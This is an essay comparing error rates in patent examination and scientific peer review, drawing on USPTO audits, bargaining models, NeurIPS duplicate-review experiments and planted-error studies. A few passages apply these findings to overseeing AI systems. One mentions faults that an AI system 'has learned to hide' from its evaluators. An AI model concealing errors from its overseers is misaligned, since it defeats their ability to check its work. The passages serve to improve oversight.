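Re-examining randomly chosen cases avoids the selection problem. The USPTO's quality reviewers do this for about 12,000 decisions a year, using a form with more than 330 questions. Harutyunyan and colleagues analysed the results for the Sunwater Institute, a policy organisation founded by the investor Matthew Chervenak, who co-wrote the report. In fiscal years 2021 to 2023, reviewers found at least one wrongly allowed claim in 7% to 8% of approvals. They found fault with 25% of final rejections in 2021 and about 20% in 2022 and 2023.

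The figures for rejections include more than wrongful rejections, because a decision counts as faulty if the examiner mishandled even one claim, including by allowing a claim they should have rejected. Rejections also contain more reasoning for a reviewer to fault. Errors were most common on obviousness, which fits the idea that evaluators find vaguer standards harder to apply, although examiners also reject claims for obviousness more often than for anything else.

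The main weakness is that the office checks its own work. An examiner's division can contest a finding before it becomes final, and a reviewer who searches the same databases may miss the same documents. Outsiders have sometimes found many more problems. In 2005, Jordan Paradise and colleagues reviewed 1,167 claims in 74 US patents on human genetic material and judged 38% of them problematic, according to de Rassenfosse and colleagues, but the sample was small and came from a contested field.

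The Sunwater report concludes that bad patents are rare and that the patent office's larger failing is rejecting good claims. It compares wrongful rejection to the government seizing someone's land without compensation. It also presents three methods as agreeing independently, although one of them is a model by Matcham and Schankerman, who both contributed to the report.

### Working backwards from the negotiation

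Matcham and Schankerman start from the exchanges between applicants and examiners, using 55 million examiner decisions on 20 million claims. They used software to turn the text of each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then measured how far each claim was from the nearest claim in any earlier US patent back to 1976.

Matcham and Schankerman then estimated the minimum distance from earlier patents that the law requires. For each examiner, they found the granted claim that was closest to an earlier patent. A careless examiner will have granted some claims that were very close, but Matcham and Schankerman assume that the most conscientious examiner never knowingly grants a claim below the legal threshold. They therefore used the largest of these minimum distances as the threshold. It was between 0.48 and 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1,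 depending on the technology.

The rest is a model of bargaining between an applicant and an examiner. The applicant exaggerates the invention to win broader rights. The examiner measures the distance with some error, and weighs the credit for finishing a case against a dislike of granting bad claims. After each rejection, the applicant narrows the rejected claims or gives up. The paper adjusts the model until simulated applications resemble real ones, then counts the simulated mistakes.

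About 83% of claims fell below the line even before the applicant exaggerated them. After negotiation, only 7% of granted claims did, though 19% of patents still contained at least one such claim. Among applications that inventors abandoned, 36% contained a valid claim, and 18% of all abandoned claims were valid. Most errors involved claims near the line. When Matcham and Schankerman gave more weight to claims further from it, the error rate fell from 7% to 2% for granted claims and from 18% to 6% for abandoned ones. According to the podcast interview *How well does patent screening work?* (Phillips and Schankerman, 2026), the paper is due to appear in *Econometrica* and the latest figures are similar.

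This evidence suggests that examiners filter out many bad claims. But the line comes from examiners' own decisions, so the model won't reveal this if even the most careful examiner is too lenient. The distance measure also considers only earlier patents. And examiners don't cause every abandoned claim, since 14% of inventions in the model become obsolete in each round of negotiation.

The simulations also bear on the prediction that, if review rewards what looks right, applicants with more attempts will get more weak work approved. Limiting applicants to two rounds, instead of letting them keep paying to continue, cut the share of patents with an invalid claim from 19% to 12%, and limiting them to one round cut it to 0.5%. But with one round, 80% of inventors didn't apply at all, and 92% of abandoned applications contained a valid claim. In the model, conscientious examiners mattered more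 than any rule. When Matcham and Schankerman instead reduced examiners' dislike of granting bad claims to 15% of its estimated strength, the share of patents with an invalid claim rose to 89%.

### Why the answers differ

| Method | Wrongful approvals | Wrongful rejections | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotions (Frakes and Wasserman) | Up to a fifth of patents | No estimate | Examiners with the most time |
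| Several offices (de Rassenfosse and colleagues) | 1.2% or 4.9% of US patents | 5.1% of US applications | The office's usual practice |
| Courts, with correction (Miller) | 28% of patents | No estimate | Judges and juries |
| Internal reviews (Harutyunyan and colleagues) | 7% to 8% of approvals | Some fault in 20% to 25% of final rejections | The office's reviewers |
| Bargaining model (Matcham and Schankerman) | 7% of granted claims, 19% of patents | 18% of abandoned claims, 36% of abandoned applications | The most conscientious examiners |

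Some of the disagreement arises because some estimates count claims and others count whole patents. US applications typically have three independent claims (claims that stand on their own). If each granted claim has a 7% chance of being invalid, the chance that at least one of three is invalid is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20%. That is close to the 19% that Matcham and Schankerman report for whole patents. Harutyunyan and colleagues prefer the figure for claims, which is much lower, but a company sued for infringement may be accused of infringing the one invalid claim.

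The choice of standard matters more. The low estimates mostly measure whether an examiner did what the office normally does, with the information it normally has. A court judges whether the patent can survive a challenge from an opponent who has paid people to look for earlier work. In the drug patents that Tu and Lemley studied, examiners had missed most of the documents that courts later relied on, and a second examiner with the same databases and similar time would presumably have missed most of them too. The single-digit figures are therefore best read as a minimum. Miller's 28% is closer to the error rate that a determined search would reveal, but it is much less certain.

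The evidence on wrongful rejection is weaker, because courts seldom review applications that were abandoned. Harutyunyan and colleagues conclude that the USPTO rejects valid claims more often than it grants invalid ones, partly because 18% is more than 7%. But the 18% is a share of the claims that were not granted, and the 7% is a share of those that were. Examiners grant about 70% of applications. If claims divide the same way, the two errors are almost equally common, with about 49 wrongful approvals and 54 abandoned valid claims in every 1,000.

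None of these researchers discusses AI oversight, but someone checking an AI system's work could use their methods. A developer who has the same team recheck approved outputs with the same tools will get a reassuringly low error rate, for the same reason the USPTO does. Giving those outputs to evaluators with different tools and training would expose more errors. A developer can also plant outputs with known faults and count how many the evaluators approve, which none of these studies could do. However, planted faults may be easier to spot than faults a system has learned to hide.

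### Prior art outside the patent files

Examiners have had particular trouble with software and business methods, such as a way of handling payments online. Court decisions in the 1990s made these much easier to patent. Miller cites Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner, who argue that the patent office had too few examiners who knew these fields, and that its examiners relied too much on searching older patents. Few people had patented software before, so the earlier work was in professional journals and descriptions of existing products.

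The court record fits this account. Miller estimates that courts would find 39% of software patents and 56% of business-method patents at least partly invalid. The rate for biotechnology was only average, although critics had grouped it with software and business methods as a newly patented field. One possible reason is that biologists publish most of their work in easily searched journals, whereas programmers often just release a product. However, an earlier version of the study of several offices (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Webster, 2016) found more mistaken grants in both software and biotechnology than in traditional fields such as mechanical engineering.

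Matcham and Schankerman's model gives the opposite result for computing. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that computer-related fields have some of its lowest rates of wrongful approval and its highest rates of wrongful rejection. The model uses later applications, from 2011 to 2013, which may account for part of the difference. But it can also miss unpatented software, as examiners once did. It compares claims only with patents, so a claim that copies a 1980s program nobody patented would look original. An evaluator of AI research could make a similar mistake by checking a proposal only against published papers when the idea first appeared in someone's code.

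### Inventions that nobody tested

The examiner of the patent on Hwang Woo-Suk's cloned stem cell line took the experiments on trust. The problem lay in those experiments, so a better search would not have stopped the patent. Patent law doesn't even require applicants to have run every experiment they describe. They may include experiments they only expect to work, called prophetic examples, as long as they don't write them in the past tense as though they had happened.

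Patents can include prophetic examples, which describe experiments that haven't been carried out and predict their results. In *Prophetic Patents* (2019), the law professor Janet Freilich used verb tenses to look for these examples and estimated that they make up at least 17% of the examples in US chemistry and biology patents. This isn't an error rate, because many of the predictions may be right, but readers easily mistake them for results. Freilich and Lisa Larrimore Ouellette examined 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples and that scientific publications had cited for a specific point. In 99 cases, the citation didn't make clear that the experiment was hypothetical.

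In at least one famous case, a court had the invention tested. Joseph Newman applied in 1979 to patent a machine that he said gave out more energy than it took in, which would break the law of conservation of energy. The examiner refused, and Newman sued. The court appointed a former head of the patent office, William Schuyler, to advise it. Schuyler found overwhelming evidence that Newman had built a working prototype, and noted that the office had offered no factual evidence against it. The judge was not persuaded and had the National Bureau of Standards test the machine. It gave out less energy than it took in under every condition the bureau tried. Newman disputed the bureau's setup, but in *Newman v. Quigg* (1989) the appeals court upheld the refusal.

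Schuyler knew patents as well as anyone, but he still reached the wrong answer from the written record. The examiner reached the right answer from basic physics, as Bonzell did with the Navy's craft, but only a measurement could convince people who didn't trust that reasoning. Newman's claim was unusually easy to test, since the bureau only had to compare the power going in with the power coming out. Testing Hwang's claim would have meant repeating a difficult cloning experiment, far more than an examiner can do in 20 hours.

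### Searching with AI

The USPTO uses AI to help with searching, the part of the job that examiners have least time for. Since 2022, examiners have had a tool that ranks earlier patent documents by their similarity to an application. In October 2025, the office began a pilot in which software searches before an examiner has looked at the case and sends the applicant a list of up to ten relevant documents. An applicant who sees a close match can then narrow the claims or withdraw early.

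Counting how often examiners use such tools is a poor way to tell whether they make fewer mistakes. It would be more useful for the office to run the search on the original applications for patents that courts have since cancelled, and compare how often the search and the original examiners found the document that decided the case. The office would also need to check what examiners do with the results, because a long list of near matches might lead a hurried examiner to reject a good claim.

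The pilot searches only patents and published patent applications, so even a perfect ranking would miss a journal article or an old product manual. Searching more sources could help with software and business methods. It would not have helped with Hwang's data, because a search can show that someone has described an invention before, but not whether it works.

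## How often referees are wrong

Peer review is easier to study than patent examination because journals and conferences have let researchers experiment on it. Organisers have sent the same paper to two committees without telling the reviewers. Editors have planted errors in manuscripts and counted how many their referees reported.

### Two committees for the same paper

Leike's figure of 77% agreement comes from NeurIPS, a conference that has tested its own reviewing twice. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat in 2021. Each copy of a paper had its own reviewers, usually at least three, and its own area chair, who weighed the reviews and recommended a decision. The reviewers did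 not know that a second copy existed.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| The same share if committees chose at random | 74% | 77% |

In 2021, the committees accepted 206 of the original copies and 195 of the duplicates. Of these 401 acceptances, 203 (50.6%) were for papers that the other committee rejected. The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so a committee choosing at random would have rejected 77.3% of the papers that the other accepted. The actual rate of disagreement was about a third lower than that.

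The other committee would have accepted 14.9% of the rejected papers, compared with 22.7% if it had chosen at random. This is again an improvement of about a third, though the committees look better when we start from the rejected papers, because even a random choice would reject most of them. The same caution about chance agreement applies to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016), where pairs of grant reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best.

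There is better evidence that reviewers struggle to tell excellent papers from good ones. NeurIPS picks a few papers for talks or special mention. In 2021 two sets of committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for this, with only three in common. Their overall disagreement was only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% for ordinary acceptance. When making these choices, the organisers also look for broad interest, which may be more subjective than quality.

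Beygelzimer and colleagues asked area chairs and senior area chairs about the papers on which two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, they said the paper was borderline. In 45% they thought their own committee was right, and in 7% they thought the other was. Some disagreements arose because one committee had found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work.

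Some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy was doing better, a weakness in the design that may have made the committees disagree more. Even so, the two experiments gave almost the same result seven years apart.

A second attempt also improves a paper's chance of acceptance. A single committee accepted 22.7% of the papers on average, but at least one of the two committees accepted 302 of the 882 (34%). This fits the prediction that people who can try more often will get more work approved, though the experiment doesn't show whether the additional papers were weak.

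### From disagreement to error

If every paper has a correct verdict, the 203 disagreements in 2021 mean at least 203 mistakes in 1,764 decisions, or 11.5%. As with patent examiners, the real number could be much higher. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the example of two committees that accept papers according to their number of references. The committees would agree perfectly but learn nothing about quality. Even a unanimous committee can be wrong. In 2021, both committees were unanimous on 24 papers but reached opposite decisions.

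With a few more assumptions, disagreement gives a more useful minimum. Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, treat each score as the true quality of the work plus a random error, as in the earlier illustration of selection. The reliability of an average of several reviewers' scores is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error / number of reviewers)

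Reliability is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated. The method uses the reliability and the share of applicants who succeed to estimate how many of the successful ones are not truly among the best.

For 2,076 proposals to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), one reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34. Proposals had 2.79 reviewers on average, which raises the reliability of their combined score to 0.59. The NIH funded 18% of the proposals. These figures imply that about 40% of the funded proposals were not in the true top 18% and that about 9% of the rejected ones were in it. The two groups are the same size, because each proposal funded by mistake displaces one that should have been funded. By the same calculation, even ten reviewers per proposal would leave about 24% of the awards going to the wrong proposals.

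The method also works for NeurIPS, though neither paper applies it there. The two committees' average scores in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59, which implies that about 37% of accepted papers were outside the true top 23%. The formula predicts that a second committee would reject 49% of the papers the first accepted, close to the actual 51%. The error rate is lower than the disagreement rate because both committees make random mistakes, so they differ from each other more than either differs from the true ranking.

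These are minimum estimates, because they count a mistake that all reviewers share as part of the paper's true quality. They also treat all mistakes alike, although most concern work close to the cut-off. Matcham and Schankerman found that most mistakes about patent claims also concern claims close to the cut-off.

Some papers may also have no single correct verdict. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 score into the part that all reviewers of a paper shared, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, personal opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. Reviewers' views of a paper's likely impact also agreed less across the two committees (a correlation of 0.27) than their overall scores did (0.55). We would expect this if people can check soundness more reliably than importance, but reviewers also had only two options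 for impact and ten for the overall score, which lowers the correlation.

Authors don't agree about quality either. In a survey at the 2021 conference, co-authors who ranked the papers they had written together disagreed about a third of the time. Cortes and Lawrence therefore warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, so that one type of paper isn't rejected everywhere.

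### Reviewers of NIH grants

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree at all about the quality of the applications, either in their scores or in their written comments. An application's outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research it proposed.

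Part of the trouble was how reviewers used the scale. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they found more weaknesses. But according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, different reviewers gave quite different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability*, object that the study used only strong applications, all of which the NIH eventually funded. Reviewers tend to agree less about applications of similar quality, just as two people estimating heights will agree less about people within a centimetre of one another than about a mixed crowd. In the paper's sample of 72 biomedical proposals with three reviewers each, the reliability of a single reviewer was 0.37. When only the top-scoring proposals were included, the estimate was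 much lower and sometimes exactly zero.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks grant review is a lottery. It is less reassuring for funders who can support only a tenth or a fifth of applicants, because they mostly have to choose among strong proposals. Erosheva and colleagues add that we can't tell from ordinary review scores how well reviewers would do at that task, because nobody had asked them to compare only the best proposals.

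Discussion doesn't solve the problem. In an earlier analysis of simulated NIH panels, Pier's team measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it was 0.67 among members of the same panel but −0.05 between panels. Members of each panel had reached a common view, but those views had little relation to one another. An outsider who saw only one panel would have taken its agreement as evidence that its view was right, much like the novice in Goldman's example who counts followers as independent experts.

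In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) looked for causes of disagreement in 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They considered the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, and the type of application. Several of these were related to disagreement, but most of the effects were small, so funders might not reduce disagreement much by choosing reviewers differently.

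### Errors planted in manuscripts

Medical journals have added known errors to a manuscript to test directly whether reviewers notice them. Studies of agreement between reviewers can't show whether they notice a particular fault.

William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial, with ten major and 13 minor errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Of the 199 who recommended a decision, 117 wanted to reject it, 67 wanted revisions and 15 would have accepted it. Reviewers found about a third of the major errors overall; those who favoured rejection found 39%, and those who favoured acceptance found 17%. Sixty-eight per cent of reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

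In the same year, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* was about to publish, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number they found. One group didn't know they were taking part in a study and did about as well as the rest, so the others probably took the test as seriously as real work.

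*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest test, with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers during the study, and each paper contained nine major and five minor errors.

| Study | Major errors or weaknesses inserted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | About 3.4 |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 |
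| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.6 |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.7 |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 |

Reviewers caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were worse at noticing errors about a study's context.

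Schroter and colleagues trained some reviewers in person and gave others a self-taught course, but neither helped much. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 review of ten trials, found little or no benefit overall. In the only one of those trials that measured error detection, trained reviewers found 3.25 errors out of nine and untrained reviewers found 2.7. The courses were short, so these results don't show that longer training would fail.

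Several referees should find more errors than one, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose each of three referees has a 29% chance of finding any given error, roughly the average in the first of Schroter's papers. If their chances are independent, at least one of them will find it with a probability of 1 − 0.71³, or 64%, so together they would find nearly six of the nine errors on average. Now suppose three errors are easy, with a 70% chance of detection, and six are hard, with a 9% chance. Each referee still finds about 2.6 on average, but the three together find only 4.4, because they tend to find the same easy ones.

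These studies may understate what reviewers notice, since a referee who has found a few fatal errors has enough to recommend rejection and little reason to list every other fault. But this can't explain why the reviewers who wanted to accept the papers found the fewest errors. Reviewers also miss errors in real papers, as well as invented ones, and AI systems have found such mistakes in published mathematics.

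Baxt's reviewers had only a short manuscript, but they didn't need the raw data to see the planted errors, such as a conclusion that didn't follow. Their difficulty was more with attention and method than with access to information. Giving overseers of AI systems the full record of a project, as the FARS reviewers had, would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Rejected papers that did well

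A third approach is to track papers after the journal's decision. *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. On average, editors and referees favoured the papers that were later cited more. Papers that referees had rated more highly received more citations, and among rejected papers, those that an editor had turned down without review received fewer than those that had gone to referees.

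However, the journals had rejected all 14 of the most-cited papers, 12 of them without review. They published only 62 of the 808 manuscripts, and picking 62 at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. The result suggests that the journals had little ability to recognise exceptional papers, not that they were more likely to reject them than other papers. Godlee, then the *BMJ*'s editor, pointed out that a journal may turn down an excellent biotechnology study because it isn't relevant to doctors.

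Editors at *Science* also reject about 80% of submissions without sending them to referees, according to *The truth about getting published in science*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. One or a few editors therefore judge most submissions on their own.

Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores for papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, which was not significant. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

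Part of that contrast may come from the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, the same effect that Erosheva and colleagues describe. But some of the reviewers' other answers predicted citations better than the scores did for the same papers. Their guesses about impact correlated with citations at 0.16, and their confidence in their own reviews at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

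Grant scores show a similar pattern. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents building on the work. A later reanalysis found that almost all of this association came from the top 2% of scores. Between the top 2% and the top 20%, the usual cutoff for NIH funding, scores carried almost no information about later success.

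All of these studies use citations as a substitute for ground truth, but citations are a poor substitute because they measure how much attention other researchers pay to a paper rather than whether it is correct. A widely used method can attract more citations than a great discovery, and people also cite papers to criticise them. A sound study that settles a minor question may attract hardly any.

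The decision to accept a paper also affects its citations. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) points out that researchers tend to cite papers from prominent journals more, while rejected papers come out later and have less time to collect citations. Both effects make editors seem more accurate than they are. But a rejected paper may also improve because of the referees' comments and then do well elsewhere, which makes the rejection look like a mistake when it wasn't. Citations are reasonable evidence that review does better than chance on average, but given these effects, we can't use them to calculate the share of decisions that were wrong.

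### The Bogdanov affair

Igor and Grichka Bogdanov were French twins famous for presenting television programmes about science. The University of Burgundy gave Grichka a doctorate in mathematics in 1999 and Igor one in theoretical physics in 2002. Around the same time, they published several papers about the origin of the universe in physics journals, including *Classical and Quantum Gravity* and *Annals of Physics*.

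In October 2002 a rumour spread among physicists that the papers were a hoax, like the nonsensical article that the physicist Alan Sokal had placed in a cultural studies journal in 1996. The brothers insisted they were serious. Specialists who then read the papers closely said they made no sense. One paper said that the plane in which a Foucault pendulum swings must line up with the initial singularity, the beginning of the universe. The mathematical physicist John Baez pointed out that the Big Bang didn't happen at a particular place, so a pendulum can't point to it. The editors of *Classical and Quantum Gravity* said the paper they had published fell short of the journal's standards.

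The examiners and referees could correctly judge that the brothers used real technical terms and wrote about a question that serious physicists were working on. Roman Jackiw of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who examined Igor's thesis, told the *New York Times* that it showed some originality and some familiarity with the jargon, and that this was all he asked. Ignatios Antoniadis, who had written a favourable report on Grichka's thesis, later told *Le Monde* that he had read it quickly and indulgently. He now thought its scientific language hid a lack of basic knowledge.

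They had not established whether the sentences added up to an argument. Checking that takes much longer, because a referee who can't make sense of a passage may not know enough to follow it. In a field with few specialists and no experiments to appeal to, referees are tempted to give the author the benefit of the doubt. Gubrud's complaint about the Navy's patents applies here too.

At least one referee was able to judge the work, though. Eli Hawkins, a mathematical physicist, reviewed one of the papers for another journal and advised against publishing it there or anywhere else. The paper's main result was that the very early universe satisfied the KMS condition, a standard mathematical definition of thermal equilibrium. Hawkins objected that any quantum system in equilibrium satisfies the condition more or less by definition. The hard part was to say which system the condition applied to,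 and the paper didn't.

The approvals also depended on one another. Igor failed to obtain his doctorate at the first attempt, and his supervisors agreed to let him have it if he published three papers in peer-reviewed journals. The university then counted the journals' decisions in his favour, even though their referees had apparently read no more critically than the examiners. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but a developer who treats one AI evaluator's approval as evidence for the next could go wrong in the same way.

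### Review load in 2025 and 2026

The NeurIPS conference received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and, according to its organisers, 21,575 in 2025. The number of reviewers has grown about as fast, from 1,474 in 2014 to more than 8,000 in 2021 and 20,518 in 2025. There is still roughly one reviewer for each paper, so the average reviewer's share hasn't increased. But NeurIPS added about 12,000 reviewers between 2021 and 2025, and many of them probably have little experience.

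Decisions were no more arbitrary in the second NeurIPS experiment than in the first, although submissions had risen more than fivefold. This is reassuring about the effect of growth, but the second experiment took place before language models could write a plausible paper.

Hullman (2026) warns of a "review death spiral" in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*. Authors normally hold back work that they expect referees to reject. If overloaded reviewers become less accurate, weak papers have a better chance of acceptance, so authors submit more of them and increase the load further.

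A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose an acceptance is worth $5,000 to an author, and a paper costs $1,120 to produce, as with the FARS system. If careful reviewers accept 10% of weak papers, submitting one brings in $500 on average and loses money. If overwhelmed reviewers accept a quarter of all papers at random, it brings in $1,250 on average, a small profit. Honest authors may not hold back many weak papers either. In the 2021 survey, the median NeurIPS author put their paper's chance of acceptance at about 70%, when the real rate was about 26%.

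There is little direct evidence yet of how the load has affected the quality of decisions. One sign is that some reviewers have stopped writing their own reports. Pangram, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI wrote 21% of the roughly 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, a position paper that compares human and AI reviews of ICLR submissions, reports that AI reviewers agree with one another too much. It also reports that they give a paper a higher score after a language model has rewritten it, even if the science is the same. If reviewers on both committees in a third NeurIPS experiment relied on similar models, the committees would agree more often, and reviewing could seem to improve while getting worse. Planting errors in submissions would be a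 better test, since two committees that overlooked the same error would both fail.

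## Whether closer expertise helps and whether novelty is penalised

If referees miss most of the errors in a paper, editors could try choosing referees who know the subject better. But with new work, the people who know a field best may also be the most attached to its existing ideas. Researchers have studied this by measuring intellectual distance, which is how far the knowledge in a proposal is from the evaluator's own field.

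### An experiment with 150 medical proposals

For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment inside a real competition at a US medical school. The school asked for research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the glands that produce hormones, and received 150 short proposals. The 12 winners got $2,500 each and a better chance at a share of $1 million in research grants.

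The 142 evaluators were all researchers at the school. Some had published on endocrine disease, some had not but had a co-author who had, and the rest had no link to the subject. Each evaluator read 15 randomly assigned proposals and scored them from 1 to 10 for their likely impact on patients, care or research. This produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

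A trained librarian labelled each proposal with about 12 terms from medicine's standard list of keywords. Boudreau and colleagues measured an evaluator's distance from a proposal by comparing these keywords with those on the evaluator's own publications. They measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs (66 for a proposal with 12 keywords) that had never appeared together in any of 21 million earlier medical articles.

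Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. The most distant evaluators scored a proposal about 1.1 points higher than the closest ones, or 0.9 points after allowing for each evaluator's general leniency. Proposals were assigned at random, so the gap did not arise because closer evaluators received worse ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) found the same tendency among 1,044 reviewers of real grant applications, who had rated their own expertise.

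A difference of one point is substantial, since the scores had a standard deviation of 2.6. When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the proposals using only the closest evaluator's score for each, the average proposal moved 32 places up or down. Times Higher Education's *Highly novel research proposals ‘being systematically rejected’* (2016) therefore exaggerated the effect when it reported that proposals in an evaluator's specialism dropped about 30 places. Two random orderings of 150 proposals would differ by 50 places on average, and some of the 32-place movement would have happened with any single evaluator, because one person's score is noisier than an average of 14.

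The second finding was that highly novel proposals scored lower. In the main estimate, the most novel proposal scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Most of this drop came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty raised the score.

This result is much less secure than the one about distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Boudreau and colleagues therefore adjusted for each proposal's topic, its author's publication record and features such as the number of figures. They had this information for only 689 pairs, or roughly 49 proposals at 14 evaluators each. Without the adjustments, the penalty was 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The adjustments may well have removed misleading differences between proposals, but the result depends so heavily on them that it needs replication.

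### Why closer evaluators might be harsher

Boudreau and colleagues considered several explanations for why evaluators gave higher scores to proposals further from their own field, and found evidence against two of them. Distant evaluators' scores were higher on average and no more scattered, whereas uncertainty alone would have made them more scattered but no higher. Evaluators were also not especially hard on novel proposals close to their own field, as they should have been if they were holding back rivals.

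The best-fitting explanation was that evaluators with closer expertise notice more problems. Authors advertise a proposal's promise, so most scientists can see it, but its weaknesses may be visible only to a specialist. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) gives the example of a proposal that claims to use the best method for a hard problem. A reviewer who doesn't know the method has to take the claim on trust. One who knows the method but not the field can judge whether it might work, but only someone who knows both can tell whether other researchers are trying something better.

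Boudreau and colleagues suggest that evaluators misread highly novel proposals because they apply existing knowledge where it no longer holds. They concede that such proposals may really be worse on average. In an earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), they reported that doubts about feasibility could explain less than half of the penalty for novelty.

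Nobody knew which proposals in the experiment deserved high scores. Evaluators with closer expertise may have given lower scores because they found real flaws, or because they held their own subject to an unreasonable standard. To tell which, we need evidence about how the research turned out.

### Separating knowledge from favouritism

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li estimated the quality of both funded and rejected applications to the NIH. Applicants for the NIH's large grants often submit nearly finished work and publish it even if they are turned down. Li therefore matched applications to papers that the same applicants published on the same topic soon afterwards, and used those papers' citations as a measure of quality. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

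Reviewers are more likely to have cited good scientists, so Li needed to separate the effect of closeness from that of the applicant's ability. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years and assess eight to ten applications per meeting, and temporary members, who assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, but the permanent members have more influence. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of permanent members.

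This can separate knowledge from favouritism. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a committee without close members funds 10% of weak applications and 30% of strong ones. If close members only favoured their own area, adding them would raise both rates, perhaps to 15% and 35%. If they were impartial but knew more, the gap would widen, perhaps to 5% and 35%. If they knew more and also favoured their area, the rates might be 10% and 40%.

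Li found that reviewers close to an applicant both favoured the applicant and helped the committee judge the application's quality. In a 2013 draft of the study, which used almost 100,000 applications, each additional permanent committee member close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in the application's quality. Decisions also tracked quality over 50% more closely when a permanent member was close to the applicant. According to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li estimated that excluding closely linked reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%. The gain from expertise is therefore small once the effect of favouritism is subtracted.

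Li's quality measure may also make close reviewers look more accurate than they are. They belong to the group of researchers who will later cite the work, so they may partly have been predicting their own field's tastes.

Close reviewers were generous at the NIH but harsh in the medical school's competition. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading, and the close ones had already cited that person's work. Anonymity can't be the whole explanation, because Gallo and colleagues found that closer experts were harsher even when names were visible. Perhaps reviewers are harsher on topics they know well but more generous to people whose work they use.

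### Whose scores predict results

Franzoni and colleagues examined 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals from 2012 to 2018, using data from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity that mainly funds medical research. They used a language model to compare each proposal's title and summary with the reviewer's publications, and treated the closest quarter of pairings as expert reviews. By this measure, an endocrinologist was an expert on a proposal about treating obese patients with pre-diabetes, but had almost no relevant expertise for one on brain disorders.

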